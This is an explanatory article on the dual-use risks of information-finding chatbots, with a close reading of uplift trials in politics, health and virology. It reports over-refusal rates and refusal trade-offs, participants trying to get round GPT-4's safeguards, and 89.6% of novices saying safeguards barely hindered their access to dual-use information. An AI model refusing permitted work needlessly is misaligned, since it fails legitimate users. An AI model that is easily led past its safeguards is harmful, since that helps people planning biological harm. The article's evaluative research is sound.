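# Dual-use risks of chatbots that find and explain information

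## What dual-use information is and how a chatbot finds and assembles it

Dual-use information is information that serves both beneficial and harmful purposes. The term "dual-use" comes from export control, where governments apply it to goods with civilian and military uses, such as a rocket that can carry either a satellite or a warhead. In the life sciences, it describes research meant to protect health that could also give someone the means to damage it. According to the World Health Organization's *Questions and answers on governing dual-use research* (2026), oversight is difficult partly because many researchers may not recognise the dual-use potential of their own work.

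A chatbot is a program that answers questions in ordinary language. It generates its answers with a language model, a system trained on large amounts of text, and many chatbots can also search the web while they answer. People use them to understand a prescription, a vaccine or a security warning, and a person planning harm can ask the same questions in the same words. This has led to a dispute over how much a chatbot adds to what a search engine already gives. It also creates a practical problem for the companies that build chatbots, which want to keep the useful answers and withhold the dangerous ones.

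### Information hazards

Philosophy has a more general term, "information hazard". *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines it as a risk that arises when true information spreads, or might spread, and so causes harm or enables somebody to cause it. A chatbot that makes up a safe dose can also hurt people, but a correct answer would fix that problem, whereas dual-use information can enable harm because it is correct.

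Bostrom lists about thirty types of hazard, five of which are relevant to instructions and know-how. A *data hazard* comes from specific details, such as the blueprint of a weapon. An *idea hazard* comes from a general idea, which may be all that a well-prepared person needs. An *attention hazard* comes from drawing attention to a particularly potent idea or fact, even one already in print. A *template hazard* comes from a model that others can copy. Bostrom was thinking of a firm's processes and of people who imitate a bad example, but a worked procedure seems to fit too. An *enemy hazard* is the increased threat from an adversary who learns something useful.

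Bostrom illustrates an enemy hazard with a burglar who knows where a family keeps its money and when it will be home. Burglary also provides an everyday example of dual-use information. Before the holidays, neighbours warn each other that an overflowing letterbox is a sign that nobody is home. A householder who hears this can ask a friend to collect the post, but a burglar can use it to find empty houses. Rewording the warning can't remove this risk, because any version clear enough to help the householder would also help the burglar.

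Nobody would ban that sentence, since most people who hear it are householders and most burglars already know it. But the defence that people already know something is weaker than it sounds. Bostrom argued that there are countless ways of doing harm, so anyone who points out the few potent ones does much of an adversary's searching for him. A covert US government test of four chatbots found that the information "wasn't new", but by Bostrom's argument that does not settle whether the answers were harmless.

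Bostrom did not conclude that people should generally hide dangerous truths. The benefits of information are often so large that the best response to a hazard is to ignore it. Suppression can also backfire. The memoir *Spycatcher* became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. Secrecy policies have also tended to serve the people who hold the secrets.

### From a question to an answer

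A traditional search engine answers a question with a ranked list of links, each with a title, an address and a line or two of text. The user has to open the pages, decide which to trust, notice where they disagree and combine the information. Traditional searches also carry nothing over from one question to the next, according to TechTarget's *ChatGPT search*.

A chatbot with retrieval, which fetches web pages or documents while answering, takes over most of that work. In simpler systems, the program pulls out the passages that best match the question, and the language model writes an answer from them in one pass. *Deep Research* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025), a survey of newer systems, describes a move from this passive approach to one in which the model steers the search. It divides the work into planning, developing questions, exploring the web and writing the report.

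A chatbot starts by breaking the question up. OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT* gives the example of a biotech researcher who asks for the latest on cancer drugs that target CCR8, a protein. ChatGPT might turn this into a short query about CCR8 drug development. After getting the results, it may send a narrower query about conferences, naming a drug candidate the researcher never mentioned. Searching an unfamiliar subject depends heavily on knowing the right terms, and the chatbot can pick these up as it searches. Google's *AI features and your website* describes a similar method now used in its search engine, a "query fan-out" in which many related searches across subtopics feed one written response.

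*Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (Yu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reduces the loop to three actions. A search returns titles, addresses and snippets; a fetch returns the full content of one page for the model to read; a stop ends the loop. After every result, the model chooses among the three again, with access to everything it has collected so far.

Larger systems run several of these loops at the same time. In the Research feature of Anthropic's chatbot Claude, a lead model plans the work and divides the question among helper models, typically three to five. The helpers search in parallel, evaluate the results, look for gaps and return their findings. The lead model combines these and either orders more searches or finishes. Another model then matches claims to sources and adds citations. According to Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent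 research system*, working in parallel cut research time by up to 90% for complex questions. In one of the company's tests, the team of models identified every board member of the information technology companies in the S&P 500 share index, which a single model searching step by step failed to do. Facts like these can all be public and still be hard to obtain in practice because collecting them is so tedious.

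The user receives a synthesis, which combines material from many sources into one answer fitted to the question. The chatbot can also fit the answer to a particular reader. OpenAI's *Research with ChatGPT* (2026) suggests asking for the same findings again as three bullet points for executives, or as an email to a customer. In an example from Google's *Introducing AI Mode in Australia*, a user requests a table comparing coffee brewing methods by taste, ease and equipment, then asks for the best grind for each. The system can interpret the follow-up only because it retains the table. A list of links can contain the same facts, but the user can't ask it to make a paragraph less technical.

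Chatbots are weak at reconciling their sources. Yu and colleagues found systems that relied on search snippets without opening the page, stopped before they had enough evidence, overlooked contradictions between sources, or filled gaps in a report with claims that none of the retrieved pages supported. The experiments were designed to expose failures, and the models tested, including GPT-5, are no longer the strongest, so the results show how such systems go wrong but give little evidence of how often current ones do. Anthropic's testers noticed that early versions of its system preferred pages written to rank well in search engines over academic papers. OpenAI still tells users that results and citations can be incorrect and that they should open the source. These errors can injure a patient who trusts the answer. They also hinder someone planning harm, but they are poor protection because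 every improvement made for the patient also helps that person.

### What becomes easier and what stays hard

Someone attempting a demanding technical task for the first time has to find the relevant information, understand it, combine pieces that no single page contains, and work out what went wrong when an attempt fails. A chatbot can make all four steps easier. Its help with the last may matter most, because a chatbot, unlike a web page, can respond to a description of a failed attempt.

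Other obstacles remain unchanged, since the person still needs materials, equipment, enough manual skill and the will to go through with it. Much manual skill is tacit knowledge, which people learn by doing or watching and find hard to write down; a recipe, for example, does not teach anyone how dough should feel. Text can even make the practical work harder. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) reports that, in a trial of its test procedure, volunteers using AI ran into invented details about the laboratory's equipment and became thoroughly confused.

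The boundary between the two groups of obstacles can shift. A chatbot that can diagnose a failed attempt from a good description provides some of the help that would otherwise come from an experienced colleague. The remaining obstacles also protect against some harms more than others. A fraudulent letter needs hardly anything beyond its text, while laboratory work needs a great deal that no text contains. So evidence that chatbots help with one kind of harm is weak evidence that they help with another.

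### Uplift: compared with what?

Whether this adds danger depends on what the person could have done without the chatbot. Uplift is how much better people do at a task with a chatbot than with other resources, usually the internet without AI. Reading transcripts cannot establish uplift, because a long and alarming answer may help no more than a search engine would have, and a dull one can help a lot if it clears up the single misunderstanding that was holding the person back. To measure uplift, researchers need to randomly assign people to attempt the same task with or without the chatbot.

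The word "uplift" has other uses, which makes company and government documents hard to compare. Gipiškis and colleagues (2026), in *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, found that the research organisation RAND applies it to any gain in human performance from access to AI, while the UK's AI Safety Institute ties it to bad actors and harmful tasks. OpenAI rarely used the term, and when it did, it meant the improvement of one model over an earlier one, with no human comparison. Gipiškis and colleagues also object that "uplift" presupposes a gain, when a trial may find no effect or a loss.

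The same effect can seem larger or smaller depending on how it is stated. In an invented example, 200 beginners try to build a working radio from a kit. Half have only the ordinary internet, and 30 of them succeed. The other half also have a chatbot, and 60 of them succeed.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in success rates | 60% − 30% | 30 percentage points |
| Risk ratio | 60% ÷ 30% | 2 |
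| Odds ratio | (60 ÷ 40) ÷ (30 ÷ 70) | 3.5 |

The difference is 30 extra successes for every 100 people who get the chatbot. The risk ratio divides the success rate with the chatbot by the rate without it, and shows that people with the chatbot were twice as likely to succeed. (The term "risk" comes from medicine, where the outcome is usually an illness.) The odds ratio does the same with odds, which are successes divided by failures. Statistical models often produce odds ratios, and readers often mistake them for risk ratios, which here would turn "twice as likely" into "three and a half times as likely".

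When success is rare, a ratio can make a small difference look large. If 3 people in 1,000 had succeeded without the chatbot and 6 in 1,000 with it, the risk ratio would still be 2, but the difference would be only 0.3 percentage points. If nobody in the internet group succeeds, as can happen in small trials of hard tasks, neither ratio can be calculated. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) nevertheless proposes a ratio as the main measure. It divides performance with AI by performance without it, so 1.0 means no gain and 5.0 means a fivefold gain. Because the ratio has no units, it can be compared across very different tasks. It is safest to read it alongside the two success rates.

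Comparison groups without AI help are getting harder to find. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of AI in chemistry and biology, warns that search engines increasingly have AI built in, so people in the "internet only" group may get AI help without asking for it. They may also use a chatbot at home. If the chatbot helps at all, this AI use in the comparison group makes the measured uplift smaller.

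Researchers disagree about what such trials should aim for. Gipiškis and colleagues want a strict statistical threshold for new causal claims, one that chance alone would pass in only 1 of 200 trials. The team that worked with volunteers in the biological laboratory thinks formal hypothesis testing makes no sense for uplift studies and prefers a rich description of how people behave with the tool. That team learned about the confusion over equipment this way, and a success rate would have hidden it. But a company deciding whether to release a model needs some estimate of the size of the uplift, and companies have had to act without a firm one. In 2025 several of them added safeguards to new models because testing could not rule out meaningful help to novices seeking biological weapons, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*. "Could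 not rule out" expresses uncertainty and does not mean that the tests measured an uplift.

### Two ways for a restriction to fail

A safeguard is any measure meant to stop a chatbot from giving dangerous help, and the most familiar one is refusal. Refusal can fail in two ways: over-refusal is declining a harmless or legitimate request, and under-refusal is answering a request that the chatbot should have declined. *When LLM Defenses Backfire* (2026) measures over-refusal as the share of safe requests that a model refuses fully or in part, and finds that very cautious defences often make a model safer but also cause needless refusals. Testers measure under-refusal by counting how often a model complies with harmful requests.

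*The Refusal--Compliance Tradeoff* (2026), an audit of 21 models, found almost no correlation between how often a model refuses harmless requests and how often it complies with harmful ones (−0.03, where 0 means none). The rate of refusing harmless requests ranged from 0.26% to 40.70%, and Airavata, which had the highest rate, still complied with 11.70% of harmful requests. Llama-3-8B refused a harmless request by saying, "I cannot create a website that features debatable content." Models like these seem to react to alarming words more than to what the person wants, so they make both errors.

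Within a single model, there is more of a trade-off between reducing needless refusals and protecting against unsafe requests. *Beyond Over-Refusal* (2025) tests ways to reduce needless refusals and cautions that they can also weaken protection, so it checks each method on both safe and unsafe requests. A developer can avoid the trade-off only by making the model better at telling the two apart.

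A request for dual-use information may not reveal what the person intends, since a householder and a burglar can type the same question about letterboxes. If 1,000 people ask and only one is a burglar, refusing them all wrongs 999 people to avoid helping one, so answering is the easy choice. The choice is harder when that one person could do grave damage, and no error rate can settle how many frustrated users it is worth to prevent that. Sorting requests by subject does not help much either. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) calls simple topic-based refusal insufficient for computer security, where the same assistance can serve both benign use and misuse. Some developers therefore focus on making the reply safe instead of judging the request. The method in OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), for example, would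 answer a question about fireworks in general terms and leave out the detail that makes an answer dangerous.

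## What users gain: trials of chatbots against search on politics and health

When a chatbot refuses a question, someone goes without an answer, and a great many people ask chatbots about health. In January 2026, Fortune's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Health in a push to become a hub* (2026) reported OpenAI's estimate that more than 230 million people a week ask ChatGPT about health and wellness. Axios' *40 million people turn to ChatGPT for health care* (2026) put the daily figure at more than 40 million people, and health care's share of all messages at over 5%. These figures are OpenAI's own, released in the week it launched a health product, and they include many questions about paperwork, such as insurance.

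KFF (2026), an American health policy research organisation, found in May that 29% of US adults used AI for health information at least once a month, up from 17% two years earlier. A Gallup survey of more than 5,500 adults in late 2025, covered in HealthDay's *One in four use AI for health information* (2026), found that one in four used AI for health information. In a KFF poll published in March 2026, 27% of all adults said they had looked up symptoms or conditions with AI in the past year, and 19% had asked it to explain a test result or diagnosis. A safeguard that reacts to medical vocabulary would mostly affect people asking questions like these.

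Popularity does not show that the answers help. That takes the same kind of randomised comparison that measures uplift.

### Political questions

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, ran such a comparison on politics. In *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*, Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025) first surveyed 2,499 eligible voters in the four days after the general election of July 2024. Among chatbot users, 32% had used one to research politics or current affairs in the previous four weeks, equivalent to 13% of eligible voters. The paper describes this as information relevant to their electoral choice, but the survey question covered any "UK current affairs or political issues", so some of these conversations may have had little to do with voting. When respondents chose their sources of political news from a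 list, 9% picked chatbots, 54% television and 29% internet search.

Much political use of chatbots is also fairly mundane. Information seeking, writing and document processing made up 89.5% of users' requests in the conversations analysed in *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

For the main trial, Luettgau and colleagues recruited 1,147 UK residents. Each rated their agreement with 16 statements, half of them false, about climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19 policy on a seven-point scale. Participants then researched two of the four issues, chosen at random, with either a search engine or a chatbot (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 or Mistral), and rated the statements again. The two issues they had not researched provided a baseline, since people may change their ratings simply because they are answering a second time.

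Researching an issue led people to believe the true statements more and the false ones less, by nearly the same amount whether they used a chatbot or search. In the statistical model, researching an issue had an effect of 0.26, and the difference between chatbot and search was 0.02 (95% interval −0.09 to 0.13).

That interval makes a large difference unlikely, but its upper end is half the total gain from doing research. Luettgau and colleagues took the result as support for "no difference" because the interval covered the range they had defined in advance as negligible, −0.05 to 0.05. The usual test of equivalence requires the reverse, an interval that fits inside the negligible range. So the claim in AISI's *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?* that knowledge rose to "almost exactly the same extent" fits the best estimate but sounds more certain than the data justify.

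The comparison with search covers only the first 1,147 of the 2,858 participants, because the other 1,711 all used GPT-4o and not a search engine. For some of them, the researchers had instructed the model to argue for one side or to support whatever the user already believed. These instructions made no detectable difference to what people came to believe.

*AI chatbots and political learning*, by Taylor and Richey, reports similar results from two nationally representative US experiments, one on crime rates and one on vaccine safety. Participants used ChatGPT, Google or no outside help. ChatGPT users learned more than people with no help and about as much as Google users, though they had a better understanding of the material they had researched.

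In the British trial, most of the chatbots could not search the web, and the search group worked without AI. Chatbots and search tools have since become more alike.

### Medical questions

Chatbots did worse in a similar trial on health. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026), three doctors wrote ten scenarios in which a person with symptoms has to decide what to do. The underlying conditions ranged from a common cold to a bleed around the brain. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed the conditions worth considering in each case.

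The team randomly assigned 1,298 UK adults to one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a comparison group that could use anything they would normally use at home. Most people in the comparison group used a search engine or went straight to a site they trusted, usually the National Health Service website. Everyone chose one of five courses of action, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions that led them to that choice.

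When given the scenarios directly, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. They chose actions about as well as the comparison group, which had no chatbot, but were worse at naming conditions. The comparison group had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition, which means it succeeded in somewhat under half of cases, compared with roughly a third for chatbot users.

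### Where the knowledge gets lost

Users may not get the right answer from a chatbot even when the model can produce it. The same gap appears when novices use chatbots to answer biology questions. Bean and colleagues searched the conversations to find where the correct medical condition was lost.

| Relevant condition named by | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model given the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
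| Model in conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant in the final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

The drop between the first two rows comes largely from what people typed. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the opening message left out important information, and the person mentioned more symptoms later in only seven of those. Patients often don't know which symptoms matter, which is why doctors interview them. Some participants also narrowed the conversation with questions like "Could this be related to stress?"

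The second drop is larger. Models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34% of the suggestions were correct. Of the conditions in participants' final answers, 38.7% were correct, so participants chose among the suggestions only slightly better than at random. Small differences in wording could also change the advice. Two people described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar messages. One received advice to lie down in a dark room, and the other received the correct advice to seek emergency care.

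Tests without real people missed most of this. When the researchers replaced the participants with a language model playing the patient, the simulated patient named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, but its scores on individual scenarios were unrelated to those of the human participants. Exam questions were also a poor guide to how well people would do. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on questions about a condition, while fewer than 20% of the people using it succeeded on the matching scenario.

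It is unclear how far these results apply to current chatbots, because the trial ran from August to October 2024 and much stronger models have since replaced all three that were tested. Bean and colleagues treat their results as a lower bound but doubt that better exam scores will automatically help real users. A model that asks good follow-up questions could probably prevent much of the first loss. The second loss also depends on how clearly the model ranks its suggestions and whether the user believes it. The participants were also healthy volunteers paid £2.25 to imagine an illness, and someone in real pain might try harder or panic.

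Both losses would also hinder a novice with a harmful aim, but a determined person can keep asking questions for much longer than a survey participant.

### What retrieval brings in

Command R+ searched the internet before answering, but its users did no better than the others. Searching also puts ordinary users at risk, because the pages a chatbot fetches may be fraudulent.

Luo, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Unsafe LLM-Based Search*, measured this risk in seven AI search engines, including ChatGPT Search, Perplexity and Grok. They took 100 websites known to be malicious, such as phishing pages that imitate a real company to steal passwords, and used a language model to turn each site's text into keywords and then into a natural question. The questions covered everyday topics such as popular software, streaming and cryptocurrency. Across the engines, 47% of responses contained a malicious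 link, and 34% cited harmful content directly in the answer.

Some engines were much better than others at filtering out the malicious pages they retrieved. With keyword queries, ChatGPT Search retrieved about three malicious addresses per query but cited only 13.2% of them, while Perplexity cited 70.7% of those it retrieved. Asking in ordinary sentences generally helped, and for ChatGPT Search it raised the number of responses with no malicious link from 39 to 60 out of 100.

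Every query behind the 47% began with a fraudulent site, so the figure doesn't measure how often ordinary questions lead to one. For something closer to a base rate, Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines*, ran 55,936 queries, mostly trending topics and related questions, through six AI search engines, Google and Bing. Malicious sites made up 0.23% to 0.34% of the sites each AI engine cited, compared with 0.23% for Google and 0.42% for Bing. AI search therefore looks about as safe as ordinary search for everyday questions.

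Luo and colleagues compared AI engines with Google and Bing on 40 queries and found the AI engines safer. But before the comparison, they had told the AI companies about the malicious sites they knew of, and some of the companies had begun to fix the problem. This biased the result in the AI engines' favour.

The links may be equally risky, but a chatbot can also take the dangerous part of a page and present it as its own advice. In November 2024, a developer lost about $2,500 after using code from ChatGPT Search that directed him to a fake website. Luo and colleagues built a defence that checks the links and rewrites the answer. Its best version dealt with 78.3% of the responses that cited malicious pages without warning the user, but it also removed about a tenth of the available information, some of it useful, even though nobody disputes which content is bad in this case.

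Searching can also affect which requests a model answers. Zhan, Budiman-Chan and colleagues found in *SafeSearch* that models set up to search the web produced harmful output more often than the underlying models did without search.

### What equal scores leave out

On this evidence, chatbots from 2024 informed people about politics roughly as well as search did, and gave them no advantage in judging symptoms. Neither result supports the claim that when a chatbot declines to answer, ordinary users lose knowledge they could not get elsewhere. But both trials gave everyone a task to finish and scored the result, so they did not measure some of what people use chatbots for.

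Chatbots can also save users time. Luettgau and colleagues found that people with a chatbot spent an average of 17.9 minutes on their research, compared with 19.8 minutes for people with a search engine. That saving is modest, though participants had only two set topics to research. Someone at home who finds ten pages of search results confusing can give up, and a trial that pays people to finish will rarely capture that.

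In KFF's March poll, 65% of people who had used AI for health said a major reason was getting quick information or support, and 36% said they felt more comfortable looking things up privately. For 19%, a major reason was that they could not afford to see a professional, and this rose to 32% among those with household incomes below $40,000. According to OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026), seven in ten health conversations on ChatGPT take place outside normal clinic hours. These figures suggest that for some users the alternative to a chatbot is no advice at all. The medical trial did not compare chatbots with no advice. The figures do not prove an advantage over search, because search engines are also free and available all night.

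Users' judgement is not enough to establish how good the advice is. In the same poll, 92% of those who had asked about physical health were at least somewhat satisfied with the answers, but Bean's participants had trouble telling right suggestions from wrong ones. About 42% of people who asked AI about their physical health did not follow up with a doctor, so a mistake could go uncorrected.

If a chatbot helps mainly by saving effort, so that people who would otherwise have given up keep going, a trial that pays everyone to finish will understate how much it helps both patients and people planning harm.

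## Novices answering biology questions with and without chatbots

One of the first studies of chatbots and biological harm was much less formal than the political and medical trials, which used harmless questions. *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (Soice, Rocha et al., 2023) describes a one-hour class exercise at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Three groups of three or four people without scientific training asked chatbots how somebody might cause a pandemic. The chatbots suggested pathogens that experts also worry about and outlined how a person might obtain them, but missed at least one important obstacle. Soice and colleagues concluded that language models would make such pathogens far more accessible. However, they call the exercise qualitative, and it could not measure uplift because no group worked without a chatbot.

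In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) compared attack plans written with and without a language model. At RAND, 15 small teams played attackers in fictional scenarios and had seven weeks to write a plan, with up to 80 hours per person. Some teams had only the internet, and others also had one of two language models from summer 2023. Specialists in biology and security rated the plans from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless). In the main comparison, of 12 teams, plans written with a model averaged 3.30 and plans written without one averaged 3.52. If models made no difference, a gap at least that large would occur about 64% of the time. But only four of those teams had no model, so the exercise could easily have missed a real effect. One of the models also refused so many detailed questions that its users went back to ordinary search.

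OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) reports a later, larger trial. Fifty biologists with doctorates and 50 students worked alone on five research tasks. Half of each group had only the internet, and the other half also had GPT-4. On a ten-point accuracy scale, GPT-4 raised the average score by 0.88 for the biologists and 0.25 for the students. Neither gain was statistically significant after OpenAI corrected for the number of comparisons, although it notes that a test of total accuracy alone would have reached significance. The biologists' larger gain is hard to interpret because they had a special version of GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions directly, while the students had the public version and spent some of their time trying to get round its safeguards.

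### The Scale AI and SecureBio trial

The models in these studies were all from 2023. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) used much stronger models, gave people more time and found a much larger effect. Most of the team worked at Scale AI, which supplies data and tests to AI developers, or SecureBio, a non-profit that works on preventing pandemics. "In silico" means on a computer, so nobody in the trial handled biological material.

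The team recruited two groups of novices. Ten people with backgrounds outside science and engineering, in subjects such as English, psychology and film, answered written questions over two months. They alternated between working with and without chatbots, so each person served as their own comparison. Another 47 people had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program in Python. They did longer tasks, many involving coding, and each person usually did only one, either with or without chatbots.

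Participants in the chatbot condition could use several models at once, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Earlier trials had mostly tested one model at a time, but real users can ask another chatbot if they doubt an answer or get a refusal. Participants in the internet-only condition could search and read anything except AI output, and they used Google's "Web" results to avoid its AI summaries.

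There were eight sets of tasks. Participants had up to 90 minutes for most of the written questions and up to 13 hours for the longest task. Every half hour, they recorded their best guess so far and how confident they were in it.

### The Virology Capabilities Test

The best known of the eight sets is SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, which covers what to do when a laboratory procedure goes wrong. Virologists wrote and reviewed its 279 questions, 172 of which require an image. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which gives results for a recent language model, the test includes potentially dual-use methods but leaves out explicitly hazardous material.

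Scores on the test look low because of its format. Each question lists four to ten statements, and the person must mark every correct one and no others. Someone who tossed a coin for each statement would get a four-statement question right one time in 16, and a ten-statement question right about one time in a thousand.

Experts find the test hard too. In SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, virologists averaged 22.1% on questions matched to their own specialities. The model o3 scored 43.8% on the whole test and outscored 94% of the virologists on the questions each had answered.

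### Who beat whom

In the Scale AI and SecureBio trial, novices with chatbots did better than novices with only the internet on seven of the eight question sets. They also outscored experts on three of the four sets with expert scores. Models working alone often scored higher than the novices with chatbots.

| Comparison group | Task set | Novices with chatbots | Comparison group's score |
|---|---|---|---|
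| Novices with internet only | Virology Capabilities Test | 27.7% | 5.1% |
| Novices with internet only | Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 41.3% | 10.4% |
| Novices with internet only | Coding task with the largest gain | 77.8% | 16.7% |
| Novices with internet only | Long-Form Virology | 53.4% | 58.2% |
| Experts | Virology Capabilities Test | 27.7% | 22.2% |
| Experts | Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 41.3% | 31.0% |
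| Experts | Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 25.3% | 32.5% |
| Models alone | Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 41.3% | 41.1% (average) |
| Models alone | Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 25.3% | 49.2% |
| Models alone | LAB-Bench | 42.2% | 60.5% |
| Models alone | Humanity's Last Exam | 27.8% | 21.1% (best model) |

The Human Pathogen Capabilities Test covers practical work with microbes that infect people, and the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test covers general laboratory techniques. LAB-Bench tests research skills such as reading figures and searching databases. Humanity's Last Exam contains very hard questions from many fields.

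Chatbots did not help on Long-Form Virology, a design task in six parts. The researchers gave every participant the published paper the task was based on, so nobody had to search for it. One internet-only participant wrote that a chatbot seemed less necessary here than on tasks that involved more searching. If that is why the chatbots didn't help, a good part of their advantage on the other tasks came from finding the right material, and someone who already knows what to read would gain less from them. This evidence is weak because only about 15 people did the task, and the researchers accidentally left a section out of the instructions, which affected three of the ten marking criteria for the final part.

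Neither group scored at all on one of the three coding tasks. That result may already be out of date. In SecureBio's *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks*, all the models tested, including several from 2026, outperformed the median expert on each of three tasks that appear to be the same ones.

### What "4.16 times more accurate" means

Zhang and colleagues summarise the overall result by saying that novices with chatbots were 4.16 times more accurate than novices without them. But 4.16 is an odds ratio, and the ratio of the two accuracy rates is smaller. After statistical adjustment, accuracy rose from about 5% to over 17%. The conversion takes three steps:

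1. An accuracy of 5% means 5 right answers for every 95 wrong ones, so the odds are 5 ÷ 95, or about 0.053.
2. Multiplying by the odds ratio gives the odds with chatbots: 0.053 × 4.16, or about 0.22.
3. Turning those odds back into a rate gives 0.22 ÷ 1.22, or about 18%.

The novices were roughly three and a half times as accurate with chatbots, since 18% is 3.6 times 5% and 17% is 3.4 times 5%. An accuracy 4.16 times as high would have been about 21%. The error is small because right answers were rare, and odds are close to rates when rates are low. The two ratios were much further apart in the earlier example of the radio kits, where success was common. *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), a commentary on the trial, repeats the mistake by describing the assisted novices as "roughly 4x more accurate".

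The uncertainty in the estimate matters more than this slip. The 95% interval for the odds ratio runs from 2.63 to 6.87. With the internet-only group at the same 5% accuracy, accuracy with chatbots would be between 12% and 27%, so even the low end would be more than double.

With chatbots, novices answered 12 or 13 more questions per hundred correctly, but they still got more than 80 wrong. Their score was more than five times as high with chatbots on the Virology Capabilities Test and about four times as high on the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test. In percentage points, however, the gain was larger on the pathogen test, at 31 points compared with 23 on the virology test.

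### Did novices really outperform experts?

On the three tests for which the table gives expert scores, the novices had up to 90 minutes per question, while the experts had only 15 to 30 and could not get help from colleagues or chatbots. Giving the novices longer was realistic, because an attacker has plenty of time. But a test of whether a novice with chatbots knows as much as a virologist would have to give the virologist the same 90 minutes. The result shows that people with no training in biology, given time and chatbots, can match a specialist who has to answer quickly. This is still remarkable, since the same people scored 5.1% on virology without chatbots.

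The ten people who answered the written questions were also an unusual group. Some participants in the trial had tested language models or written prompts for them, so they were probably better than most novices at getting answers. Their inexperience in biology was self-reported, and one participant in the internet-only condition wrote about using past laboratory experience. With only ten people, one or two skilled members could noticeably raise the average. This is a bigger problem when comparing their scores with the experts' than when comparing chatbots with the internet, because the same people were tested in both of those conditions.

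Differences in effort are harder to rule out as an explanation. The ten participants were mostly staff paid by the hour, with no bonus for right answers, and they could stop if they had made no real progress since the last half-hourly check. They also knew when they were working without AI, and might have given up sooner in the internet-only condition when they got stuck on technical papers. Scores in that condition hardly improved over time, while scores with chatbots rose on most of the tests. If chatbots helped partly by keeping people working, that would still be real help.

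These weaknesses make the exact size of the effect uncertain, but they seem unlikely to explain all of the difference between 5% and 28% on the same test.

### How people used the chatbots

After each task, participants wrote notes about how it had gone, and a language model sorted the notes by theme. Zhang and colleagues present the results as percentages of participants, but the percentages for the chatbot condition fit counts out of 77, and only 57 people took part in the whole trial. Each of the 77 seems to be one person's work on one set of tasks, which would mean that some people are counted several times.

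In 80.5% of these cases, people asked a model outright for the answer, and in 93.5% they used one for research. In 83.1% they checked something in a model's output, and in 51.9% they expressed doubt about which of several models to trust. One person found that Claude and Gemini gave conflicting answers about an option in a virology question, and did some outside research to settle it.

People who deferred more to the models tended to score higher. Novices have little basis for overruling a model, and if the model is usually right, overruling it will usually be a mistake. However, the trial did not randomly assign people to defer, so the better participants may also have known when to trust the models.

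The clearest change in the notes was in how often people found and fixed a serious error. Zhang and colleagues estimate that chatbot access increased the share of responses in which this happened by 37.2 percentage points, though the 95% interval is wide, from 5.6 to 66.5 points. They found no significant change in how often people did their own research or explained their reasoning, so they suggest that correcting errors may account for more of the improvement than explanations or information gathering. However, the result on Long-Form Virology suggests that finding sources also matters. When asked which kind of help was most useful, 35% of participants chose explanations of concepts, 25% chose finding information and only 12% chose spotting errors.

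The chatbots also made people more confident, and their confidence was better justified than the internet-only group's. When participants said they were 100% sure, they were right about 45% of the time with chatbots and 35% without. Even with chatbots, then, they were wrong more often than not when they felt certain, which would be a serious problem for anyone who acted on the answers.

### Why the models often did better alone

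In the medical trial, people using a chatbot did much worse than the same model working alone, and the results for biology novices were similar. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which answered a third of participants' messages, scored 37.6% by itself on the full Virology Capabilities Test, according to SecureBio. That is about ten points more than the assisted novices scored on 60 questions selected from the test. On the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test, the novices scored lower than the experts even though they had access to models that could outscore the experts.

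Zhang and colleagues think participants used the models less effectively than they could have and relied on them too little. The scoring probably made this worse, since a participant who made one wrong change to a correct list of statements got no credit for the question.

Part of the gap may also come from comparing the novices with the best model. Researchers can identify that model after marking the answers, but a participant who gets conflicting answers from two models has to guess which is right. The novices scored about the same as the average model on the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test.

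People and models together clearly beat the best model alone only on Humanity's Last Exam, and that result is weak. The trial used 18 of the exam's questions, so a score of 27.8% is about five right answers. Some participants also found the exam's questions posted in full online, so the researchers stopped collecting data for it early.

Most of the novices could therefore have scored higher by giving the question to a good model and accepting its answer, so the measured uplift is a poor guide to the most that a chatbot could add. People may learn to use the models better, and deferring to a model requires no knowledge of biology.

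### The 89.6% figure

The trial's most alarming claim, which Zhang and colleagues make in their summary, is that 89.6% of participants "reported little difficulty" obtaining dual-use information despite safeguards. Scale Labs, the company's research arm, says nearly 90% indicated that they met no meaningful barriers.

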